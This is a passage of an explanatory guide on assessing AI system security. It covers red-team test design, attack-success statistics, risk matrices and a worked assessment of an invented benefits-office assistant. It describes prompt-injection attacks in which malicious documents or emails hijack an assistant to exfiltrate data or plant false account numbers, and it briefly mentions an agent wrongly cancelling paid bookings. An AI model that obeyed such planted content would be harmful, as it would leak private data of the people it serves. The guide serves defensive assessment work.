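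The AICPA has a similar concern about the wider market. In May, it alerted accountants who review other firms' work to SOC 2 engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures. Such work does not meet professional standards, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). One file often doesn't reveal the problem, so reviewers who see warning signs may compare about five from different partners at the firm. Many of the accountants who criticise cheap reports compete with the firms that sell them, but a buyer can easily check for copied text. An assessor can compare the report with any others they have seen by the same auditor, and can ask the auditor for its latest peer review.

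Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests asking what has changed since the audit report, such as new infrastructure or a new security team. It also recommends being curious about an auditor that finds no incidents at any of its many clients.

### What questionnaires can tell a buyer

There is little evidence on how well security questionnaires predict incidents. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues listed basic questions about AI security assessments that researchers still need to answer: whether the assessments find real vulnerabilities, whether different assessors reach the same results, and whether organisations that score well have fewer incidents. Until someone answers the last question, a buyer should not treat a score of 92% as a forecast of how many incidents an organisation will have.

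The link between suppliers' answers and their security incidents would be hard to measure. A large, careful company may report more incidents than a small, careless one because it attracts more attackers and notices more of what they do. Suppliers also know which answers buyers want. If buyers reward a "yes" to "Do you scan your models?", suppliers have more reason to buy a scanner than to read its results.

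Questionnaires are still useful for deciding what to test, and they put the supplier's claims in writing. They work best when the assessor can check the answers. "How many accounts can read customer prompts?" is better than "Do you restrict access to customer prompts?", because the assessor can compare the number with an exported list of those accounts. If the supplier answers "four" and the export lists 19, the assessor should check the other answers more closely too.

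### Tests for each group of questions

Before trusting a clean result, the assessor should confirm that the test can detect a problem at all.

| Questions about | Test | How to confirm that the test works |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Scan the model files, and trace the running version back to its parts | Add a harmless file that the scanner should reject |
| Hosting | Scan from outside, and compare the settings with real attempts to connect | Make a permitted connection and check that it succeeds |
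| Access | Try the same action from a permitted account and a forbidden one | Check that the permitted account succeeds |
| The whole system | Have independent testers attack it | Turn off the safeguards on a test copy and check that some attacks succeed |

The assessor should trace in both directions. Starting from the running system may reveal a model or package that has no record, while starting from an approved change, such as last month's security fix, may show that the change never reached the live system.

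For hosting, the assessor should compare the written settings with what the network does. If the firewall's settings block the model server from reaching the billing database but a connection still succeeds, there may be a second, undocumented route. Scans should also cover the test systems, which may hold copies of real data.

Two-account tests should cover changing and deleting records as well as reading them. Three kinds of user, four kinds of record and three actions make 36 combinations, which is few enough to test them all. If ordinary software enforces the permissions, one attempt at each combination is usually enough, because the same request should get the same answer. If the model's output affects the result, the assessor has to repeat the attempt.

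The first three kinds of test check individual safeguards. Adversarial testing of the whole system shows whether an attacker can get past them in combination. For the law firm, the testers might work on a copy of the assistant with invented emails but the same model, settings and permissions as the live one. The agreement could set these terms:

- **Starting point:** The testers can email the partner and know how the assistant works, but they have no password.
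- **Goals:** Get a planted settlement figure out of the mailbox, or get a false bank account number into a draft without triggering a warning.
- **Effort:** Two testers have ten working days and may revise their attacks after each failure.
- **Proof of success:** The figure arrives on the testers' own server, or the false number appears in a saved draft. A model's claim that it has sent something does not count.
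- **Records:** The testers hand over every attempt, including the failures, with times and versions.

The testers should not work for the company that built the assistant or sells its filter. Gekker and colleagues recommend separating auditing from advice, rotating assessors and preventing whoever pays from influencing the result. They also propose "purple-teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together so that the defenders can improve their detection during the tests. This is a good way to strengthen a system, but some of the testing has to be unannounced if the buyer also wants to know whether the supplier would notice a real attack.

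When the supplier fixes a problem, the testers should try variations as well as the original attack.

### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose that each attack has the same chance p of succeeding, and that one attempt does not affect another. The chance that all n attempts fail is:

(1 − p)^n

If an assessor makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. The assessor finds the usual 95% upper bound by setting this equal to 5% and solving for p, which gives about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of the bound.

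A 1% success rate may sound low, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 further attempts, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

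A supplier that reports "no successful attacks in 30 attempts" has therefore shown very little. If one attack in 300 succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate rises only to about 1.6%, but the attacker has an email that works at least some of the time, and they can send it again.

These figures are misleading when the attempts are not independent. If the assessor sends ten different emails 30 times each and all 300 attempts fail, that is strong evidence about those ten emails but much weaker evidence about an eleventh. For estimating what share of all possible malicious emails would work, the sample size is ten, so the upper bound is about 26%.

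Adaptive attackers also violate the assumption, because they learn from each failure. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt. If that chance stayed constant, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 10%. If the chance per attempt doubled after every 20 attempts, the overall chance would be about 46%. Real attackers can improve much faster. For example, US and UK government testers raised one agent's hijacking rate from 11% to 81% by writing new attacks.

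The 1% bound therefore applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. A useful report also gives the number of distinct attacks, the testers' skill and time, and whether they could revise their attempts. The time to the first success is often more informative than a percentage. If two testers needed six days to extract the settlement figure, the firm has some idea of the effort an attacker would need, although a luckier or more skilled attacker might need less.

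### The July 2026 agenda for AI security

Two assessors can follow all this advice and still choose different tests. Gekker and colleagues argue that AI security has many standards but few practical ways to verify compliance. They want repeatable procedures for sampling, interviews and technical tests, and want assessors to acknowledge what nobody can yet measure.

Their agenda ranked such protocols seventh in importance. To produce the ranking, the researchers first interviewed five experts, out of 30 they had invited, and drew up about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort. The researchers then counted existing work on each topic and calculated:

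cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers converted 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given the participants. A 5 therefore counted ten times as much as a 4. Assessment protocols averaged 36.8, so roughly a third of the raters gave them a 5. If one more person had given them a 5 instead of a 4, they would have risen from seventh place to fourth or higher. The exact order is therefore sensitive to single ratings, as the researchers partly acknowledge when they warn about small groups and the amplification of extreme ratings.

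Assessment protocols also scored second-highest for cost-effectiveness, and specifications for top-tier adversarial testing scored third. Three of the agenda's authors work at Irregular, an assessment firm that sells both kinds of service. Two of them co-founded the firm and hold shares in it, and the firm's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes monitoring tools for agents. The agenda is good evidence that experienced people see a gap in assessment methods, but weak evidence that filling it matters more than the projects ranked just below.

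### Ratings derived from engineering records

One way to make assessors more consistent is to turn their decisions into fixed rules. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, proposed a system that does this in four steps:

1. An assessor looks for particular engineering records, such as a lock file or a scanner's settings, and scores each control from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong).
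2. The software combines the controls into defences. A defence can be no stronger than its weakest mandatory control. Where several controls can substitute for one another, the strongest counts.
3. The software matches the defences to attack techniques in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems.
4. Each technique gets a feasibility rating from 0 to 3, where 3 means that an attacker could carry it out most easily. If any core defence is absent, the rating is 3.

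Suppose a defence has two mandatory controls, which score 2 and 1, and two substitutes, which score 0 and 3. Its strength is 1, because the weaker mandatory control limits it. If it is the only core defence against a technique, the technique gets a feasibility rating of 2. Anyone who disagrees can trace the rating back to the control and the file that supports its score.

Huang and colleagues tried the framework on five open-source AI projects, including the inference server vLLM. They could use only 15 of their 62 controls, because public code does not show things like staff training or incident exercises. When they added an automatic parts list and a security scan to copies of two projects, the rating improved for one of 54 techniques in each project. A change this small is believable because neither addition would stop a stranger from using an unprotected model.

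They also proved mathematically that the rules always produce a rating and that improving a control never makes a rating worse. The proof applies only after a person has chosen the rules and scored the controls, and both steps depend on judgement. A second assessor scored two of the projects from the same files. The two assessors agreed exactly in 18 of 30 cases and differed by more than one point only once, when one scored a project's vulnerability scanning 0 and the other scored it 2. Most disagreements arose where a document described a practice but no file showed that anyone enforced it.

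The choice of rules had a larger effect. When Huang and colleagues treated every control as mandatory, all five projects got the worst possible rating for every technique, and no improvement they tested made any difference. Under the original rules, only one project did that badly, an example program that classifies pictures of cassava leaves.

That program's rating also lacks context, because the researchers could not know how people used the five projects and gave every successful attack the same impact. In a real assessment, the system's owner would set the impact, and misclassifying a leaf in a demonstration would count for much less than leaking a client's correspondence. The framework also scores a project's safeguards, not the flaws in its code. The vLLM snapshot dates from 20 January 2026, shortly before vLLM's developers disclosed a flaw that let attackers take over a server with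 a malicious video. A score for vulnerability scanning would not have revealed that flaw.

Fixed rules are best for repetitive checks. The law firm's supplier could run them on every release and investigate whenever a rating gets worse. Nobody could quietly relax the standard to meet a deadline. A person still has to notice what the rules leave out. The supplier's code could get the highest ratings for its lock file, scans and parts list while the firm's mail server, which the rules don't cover, still allowed the assistant to send email.

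## A worked assessment, from scope to decision

The city benefits office in this example is invented, as are its suppliers, test results and costs. Its 60 caseworkers handle 20,000 case files, which contain details of claimants' income, health and families. The office wants an assistant that can read the files, draft letters and send email.

A software contractor offers an application with a choice of two models. One is a large provider's model, to which the application sends each request over the internet. The other is an open-weight model that the contractor has fine-tuned on the office's old letters and runs on rented machines (the self-run model). The assessor comes from the city's security team and does not report to the director of benefits, who will make the decision.

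### The system and the pass conditions

The assessor starts by describing how a letter gets written:

1. Claimants email the office or upload documents such as payslips, which go into their case files.
2. A caseworker signs in to the application and asks for a letter.
3. The application searches the case files and letter templates. It sends the results to the model, along with the request and its standing instructions.
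4. The model returns a draft or asks the application to send an email.
5. The application saves the draft or sends the email from its own account, and logs each step.

Data crosses three main trust boundaries: claimants' documents enter the model's input, case details go to the machine that runs the model, and email leaves the office. The assistant therefore handles private data and untrusted content and can send data outside the office, so a hijacked model could leak files.

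The scope covers the application, both models and the mail account. It leaves out the case system itself, which the city tested in May, and the head of IT has accepted that exclusion in writing. Before any testing, the director sets two conditions that good results elsewhere cannot offset:

- The assistant cannot send email to anyone except the claimant whose case is open.
- A caseworker cannot use the assistant to see a file that they could not open themselves.

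### Ten questions and what the checks found

| Question | Answer received | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Development** | | | |
| 1. Which exact model does the application use? | Provider: "the current version". Self-run: a named model, fine-tuned in August | Provider: request logs. Self-run: file hashes, which match the release record | The provider's model can change without notice |
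| 2. What data did the developers use? | Both: web pages, with no list. Self-run: also 5,000 old letters "without names" | A random sample of 200 letters, of which 7 still identify someone | Both base models' data are unknown; the self-run model may reveal claimants' details |
| 3. Who can change the code or the standing instructions? | Nobody, without a second person's approval | An engineer tries to release a harmless change alone, and the system blocks it | Pass |
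| **Hosting** | | | |
| 4. Who can read case details on the model's machines? | Provider: approved reviewers, for 30 days. Self-run: two engineers, for 30 days | Provider: the contract. Self-run: an exported list of five accounts | The city cannot check the provider's answer; the contractor has three unexplained accounts |
| 5. In which country does the model run? | Both: "this one" | Provider: the contract, which covers only storage. Self-run: the cloud settings | The provider may process case details abroad |
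| 6. How quickly do serious security fixes go in? | Provider: "promptly". Self-run: within 14 days | Provider: an auditor's report with no exceptions. Self-run: the deployment log | One of the contractor's fixes took 41 days |
| **Access** | | | |
| 7. Which files can a caseworker reach through the assistant? | "Only their own team's" | Two test accounts and an invented fact in one team's file | Fail: the other team's account gets the fact |
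| 8. To whom can the assistant send email? | "Claimants" | A test message to an outside address | Fail: the message arrives |
| 9. Can a claimant's document hijack the assistant? | Provider: "our model resists this". Self-run: "we filter inputs" | 40 different malicious documents, five attempts each, on a copy with invented files | Provider: 3 documents work at least once. Self-run: 14 do |
| 10. Can staff trace a bad letter to its cause? | "Yes" | An engineer traces a planted phrase from an email back to an upload | Pass |

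Neither of the director's conditions is met, and changing the model would not help, because the faults are in the contractor's application. The provider's model does better in the hijacking test, but an attacker needs only one document that gets through. The assessor therefore treats both models as hijackable and relies on the application to limit the damage.

If the sample of letters is typical, about 175 of the 5,000 identify someone. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) advises treating a model as sensitive information if sensitive information has changed it, as it has here.

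### Rating the findings

A rating combines how likely an event is with how much harm it would do. CDDO's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, which the UK government publishes for public bodies, scores each from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores.

| Score | Likelihood | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 |
| 2 | 5–20% | £10,000–£50,000 |
| 3 | 20–50% | £50,000–£200,000 |
| 4 | 50–80% | £200,000–£1 million |
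| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1 million |

The assessor estimates likelihood over one year, because a likelihood means little without a period. Money is a poor measure of some harms. The toolkit has separate scales for harm to the public, but they measure delays, complaints and costs. It lists loss of privacy among the impacts it gives no numbers for, and suggests asking the people affected and experts to help score these. The director decides to give a score of 5 to any leak that could reveal a claimant's address to someone dangerous, whatever it costs the city.

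To judge how likely an attack is, the assessor can split it into steps that must all succeed. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) does this for a similar system, an agent that answers customers' email for a small booking company. To steal other customers' records, a malicious customer has to hijack the agent and then get the data out. The researchers rated the likelihood of each step by its easiest route, and that of the whole attack by its hardest step.

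The risk started at 9, the maximum on their scale. Running the agent's commands in a container with no network access left it at 9, because the email tool worked outside the container. Limiting who could receive email and removing links that could carry data reduced the risk to 3. The likelihood of hijacking stayed high throughout. These ratings are expert judgements about a modelled system. The researchers acknowledge that their method may understate the risk when an attacker has several moderately good routes.

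They also rated accidents, such as when the developer asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings and it cancels the paid ones too. The benefits office needs to consider accidents because an assistant could send a letter to the wrong claimant even with no attacker involved.

The assessor rates the office's main risks before and after the planned controls:

| What could happen | Planned control | Provider's model | Self-run model |
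|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious document makes the assistant email files to an attacker | Software takes the address from the open case, and a caseworker confirms each email | 3 × 5 = 15, then 1 × 5 = 5 | 4 × 5 = 20, then 1 × 5 = 5 |
| The assistant sends one claimant's details to another by mistake | The model receives only the open case | 4 × 3 = 12, then 1 × 3 = 3 | 4 × 3 = 12, then 1 × 3 = 3 |
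| A caseworker reads another team's files | The search applies the case system's permissions | 4 × 3 = 12, then 1 × 3 = 3 | 4 × 3 = 12, then 1 × 3 = 3 |
| The model changes, and its letters or its resistance to attack get worse | A fixed version and nightly tests | 4 × 3 = 12, then 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 3 = 3, unchanged |
| The model reveals details from old letters | Fine-tune the base model again, on invented letters | Does not apply | 2 × 4 = 8, then removed |
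| An intruder takes over the machines that run the model | Faster security fixes | 1 × 5 = 5, unchanged | 2 × 5 = 10, unchanged |

The "after" ratings are forecasts until the assessor has tested the controls. The contractor's promise of faster fixes does not lower the last rating, because the contractor had already promised 14 days and taken 41.

### One changed assumption

After controls, the highest rating is 6 for the provider's model and 10 for the self-run model, so the provider's model looks safer. But the city's IT department has staff on call and installs serious fixes within two days. If it ran the rented machines instead of the contractor, the likelihood of a takeover might fall from 2 to 1, and that risk's rating from 10 to 5. The self-run model's highest rating would then be 5, and it would look safer than the provider's model.

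The director should not choose a supplier because 5 is less than 6, though. The scores are too crude for that.

### Why multiplied scores can mislead

The numbers 1 to 5 show only order, like places in a race. A runner who comes fourth has not necessarily taken twice as long as the one who comes second. Krisper (2021) therefore argues in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that multiplying such numbers has no defined meaning.

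Multiplying the scores can even put risks in the wrong order. On the toolkit's scale, an 18% chance of losing £900,000 scores 2 × 4 = 8, while a 55% chance of losing £55,000 scores 4 × 3 = 12. But the first risk has an average loss of £162,000, more than five times the second's average of about £30,000.

Krisper gives a similar example from a US military standard. A leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour, which adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, gets a medium rating, while a leak of ten pounds once a week gets a high one.

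The ranking can also depend on whether 1 is the best or the worst score, a flaw that SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, includes in its criticism of these matrices. Suppose one risk scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact, and another scores 3 for both. The products are 5 and 9, so the second risk looks worse. If the scale is reversed so that 1 is worst, the first risk scores 1 and 5, and the second risk's scores don't change. The products are still 5 and 9, but a lower product is now worse, so the first risk looks worse.

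*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. A matrix can do worse than chance when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is true of many security risks.

The practice remains common. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, multiplies the two scores. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some AI developers include basic matrices in their safety frameworks. Huang and colleagues kept impact constant in their experiments, partly to avoid "false precision" from disputed assumptions.

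Krisper would abandon matrices, while Cox recommends using them cautiously and carefully explaining the judgements behind them. Cox's position suits a small office better, because a matrix quickly separates urgent problems from minor ones and few offices have good data on attacks against AI systems. The office should not use a matrix to decide between two close options.

### Ranges, scenarios and fixed conditions

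The assessor can compare the options in money instead. They differ mainly in two risks that would remain after the other controls: a takeover of the machines, which might cost £2 million, and a harmful model change, which might cost £100,000. Multiplying each risk's chance by its cost is valid because both are real quantities.

| Option | Yearly chance of takeover | Yearly chance of harmful change | Average yearly loss |
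|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's model | 1% | 10% | £20,000 + £10,000 = £30,000 |
| Self-run by the contractor | 6% | 1% | £120,000 + £1,000 = £121,000 |
| Self-run by the city | 1% | 1% | £20,000 + £1,000 = £21,000 |

The order reverses here too, and the table helps to show why. If the chance of a takeover depended only on how long flaws stay open, cutting 41 days to two would reduce it from 6% to about 0.3%. The assessor uses 1% to allow for other ways in, such as stolen passwords. The self-run model costs less on average if the chance of a takeover is below about 1.45%:

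p × £2,000,000 + £1,000 = £30,000, so p = 1.45%

Nobody knows these chances to the nearest percentage point, so the assessor also gives ranges for the takeover risk. A chance of 0.2–3% with the provider means an average yearly loss of £4,000–£60,000. The ranges are 2–15% and £40,000–£300,000 with the contractor, and 0.3–4% and £6,000–£80,000 with the city's IT department. The contractor is probably the worst choice, but the assessor cannot tell from the evidence which of the other two is better.

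Krisper also recommends running a simulation. Software picks a value from each range, calculates the year's loss and repeats this thousands of times. The results show, for example, how often the loss exceeds £1 million, which the director can compare with what the city could afford. This is more informative than an average, which is the same for a 1% yearly chance of losing £2 million as for a certain yearly loss of £20,000. The results still depend on the ranges people choose.

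Scenarios can reveal problems that don't show up in the numbers. Suppose a claimant has moved to escape a violent former partner, and the case record still contains an old email address that the partner can read. The assistant sends a letter there that shows the claimant's new home address. The control that takes the recipient from the case record would not prevent this. The assessor had rated that control highly and found the gap only by working through the scenario with a caseworker.

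The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also offers organisations several techniques to choose from, including scenarios, attack trees and quantitative methods, according to JD Supra's *UK NCSC revises risk management guidance*.

Some failures should block approval regardless of the other results. If the office averaged its scores, good logging could make up for an assistant that emails strangers. The director's two conditions prevent that. Both options fail them, so neither can go live yet.

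### The decision

The director chooses the provider's model because of the contractor's record on security fixes. The city's IT department could not take over the machines before autumn 2027, so the director will reconsider the self-run model then.

A city can borrow the formal process that US federal agencies use for such decisions. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), a senior official reviews the evidence and decides whether to explicitly accept the risk. The official can set an end date, limit the number of users, restrict what the system can do or require extra logging. If the risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it immediately, the official refuses approval, and the system must stop if it is already running.

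The director approves a trial for ten caseworkers from 1 February to 30 July 2027. The assistant may only draft letters, and the contractor removes its mail account's permission to send. The trial can start only when the first five conditions are met:

| Condition | Owner | Deadline | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application gives the model only the open case, and checks the caseworker's permission | Contractor's lead engineer | 15 January | The assessor repeats the two-account test |
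| The application asks for a dated model version | Contractor's lead engineer | 15 January | A week of request logs |
| The provider processes case details only in this country | City's contracts manager | 22 January | A signed contract change and an export of the account settings |
| Cases with a protected address stay out of the system | City's records manager | 22 January | The assessor tries to open 20 such cases through the assistant |
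| Staff can turn the assistant off and write letters by hand | Head of casework | 29 January | A timed exercise |
| Software takes each recipient from the open case, and a caseworker confirms the address and the email | Contractor's lead engineer | 30 April | The assessor tries to send to other addresses and tests new malicious documents |

Under the last condition, sending email needs separate approval from the director. If that condition's deadline passes, the trial can continue with drafts only. If someone breaches any other condition during the trial, the director can withdraw approval, as NIST's process also allows.

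CDDO lists four ways to treat a risk, and the office uses all of them. It avoids the worst risk by keeping protected addresses out, and limits others with controls. It transfers some of the cost to the provider through the contract, though a claimant whose details leak is no better off if the provider pays the city. The director accepts what is left, the residual risk, in a signed statement:

> I accept these risks until 30 July 2027. A claimant's document can still alter a draft, and the caseworker may not notice. The provider keeps case details for up to 30 days, and the city cannot check who reads them. The model may have a backdoor that our tests missed. An intruder at the provider could copy case details, which could endanger claimants and cost the city about £2 million.

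The director should sign this statement, because the director has the authority to stop the project and is responsible to the public if it goes wrong. The assessor should not sign it, because someone who has accepted a risk has a reason to play it down later. The contractor cannot sign it, because it is not responsible for the office's service. If the director leaves, the successor has to review the evidence and sign again, as NIST also requires.

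### When to assess again

The approval covers the system as it was when the assessor tested it. The office agrees in advance which events will reopen the assessment:

| Trigger | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider retires the current one | Hijacking, the quality of letters and every safeguard that depends on the model |
| New data source | The office adds medical reports | Permissions, retention and who can add documents |
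| New tool | The assistant can change a payment | The whole path from a claimant's document to the payment |
| New user group | Advisers from a charity get accounts | Sign-in, permissions and removal of accounts |
| New host | The city's IT department runs the model | All the hosting questions, and deletion at the old host |
| Incident | A claimant receives someone else's letter | The cause, and any other control with the same weakness |

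NIST advises checking only the controls that a change affects and reusing earlier results where possible. A new letter template may need a ten-minute review, while a tool that changes payments justifies new attack tests. The office should also reassess before the approval expires and when it learns of a specific threat, such as criminals targeting benefits offices.

After an incident, the head of casework should be able to turn off the affected function immediately. An investigation can take weeks, and the assistant could send many more letters in that time.

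### Model updates and silent changes

Provision 5.4.1-2 of ETSI's EN 304 223 recommends that developers treat a major update to an AI system as a new version of the model and test its security again. The standard does not require this or define "major", so the office's contract makes the tests compulsory and counts any new model version, further fine-tuning or new tool as a major update.

Pinning a dated version prevents silent changes to the model, if the provider keeps its promise not to alter that version. The provider might still change the filters around the model or its default settings.

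The office can look for unannounced changes by running the same tests every night on a copy of the system with invented files. In the original test, the 40 malicious documents hijacked the provider's model in 4 of 200 attempts, or 2%. Because the model's answers vary, 5 or 6 successes the next night would be little evidence of a change. If the true rate stayed at 2% and the attempts were independent, ten or more successes would occur on fewer than one night in 100, so the contractor can set the alarm at ten. A lower threshold would catch smaller changes but cause more false alarms. The assessor adds new documents every few months to cover new kinds of attack.

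Pinning also works only until the provider retires the old version. ETSI recommends that developers help operators prepare for changes, for example by giving them early access to new versions. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, suggests automated tests to confirm that a chatbot's safeguards still work with a new model. For other systems, the guide describes introducing updates in stages, with a way to return to the previous version. The office could try a new version on the test copy, give it to two caseworkers for a week and then switch everyone.

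To be able to roll back to an old model, the contractor should save the model version, standing instructions, settings and application code as one set, because nobody has tested new instructions with an old model. It should also practise restoring the set. Rollback is possible with the provider's model only until the provider retires the old version, and with the self-run model for as long as someone keeps the files.

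Rolling back a faulty version does not recall letters already sent. If the version ran for three days, the office has to use its logs to find every letter from those days and correct the wrong ones.

### Deleting the data and the models

When an operator or developer retires a system, ETSI requires them to involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. At the office, the custodian is the city's records manager, who first decides what to keep. Letters the office sent are official records, and the law may require the city to keep them for years. Drafts, prompts and search indexes are usually not official records.

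The records manager then needs a list of every copy. For the provider's model, the list includes the application's logs, the search index, test copies, backups and any files stored with the provider. If the provider keeps prompts for 30 days, deletion is not complete until at least 30 days after the last request. The contractor also cancels the assistant's accounts and keys so nobody can use them to reach the case system later.

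The self-run model would leave more to delete. Its weights may contain details from about 175 identifiable letters, so the contractor would have to delete the fine-tuned model, the versions saved during training and every backup. The city can't destroy a rented disk, but if the contractor encrypts the files from the start, destroying every copy of the key will make them unreadable.

The contractor might prefer to keep the fine-tuned model and sell it to another city. Under EN 304 223, it would have to involve the data custodian before transferring or sharing ownership of the model. The records manager should refuse, because the other city's staff might be able to extract claimants' details. The contractor could instead offer a model fine-tuned only on invented letters.

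To check the deletion, the assessor can search the contractor's storage and backups for one of the invented claimants from the tests. A match proves that a copy remains. Finding nothing is weaker evidence of deletion, because the search covers only the places the contractor disclosed. The city has to rely on written confirmation for the provider's systems.
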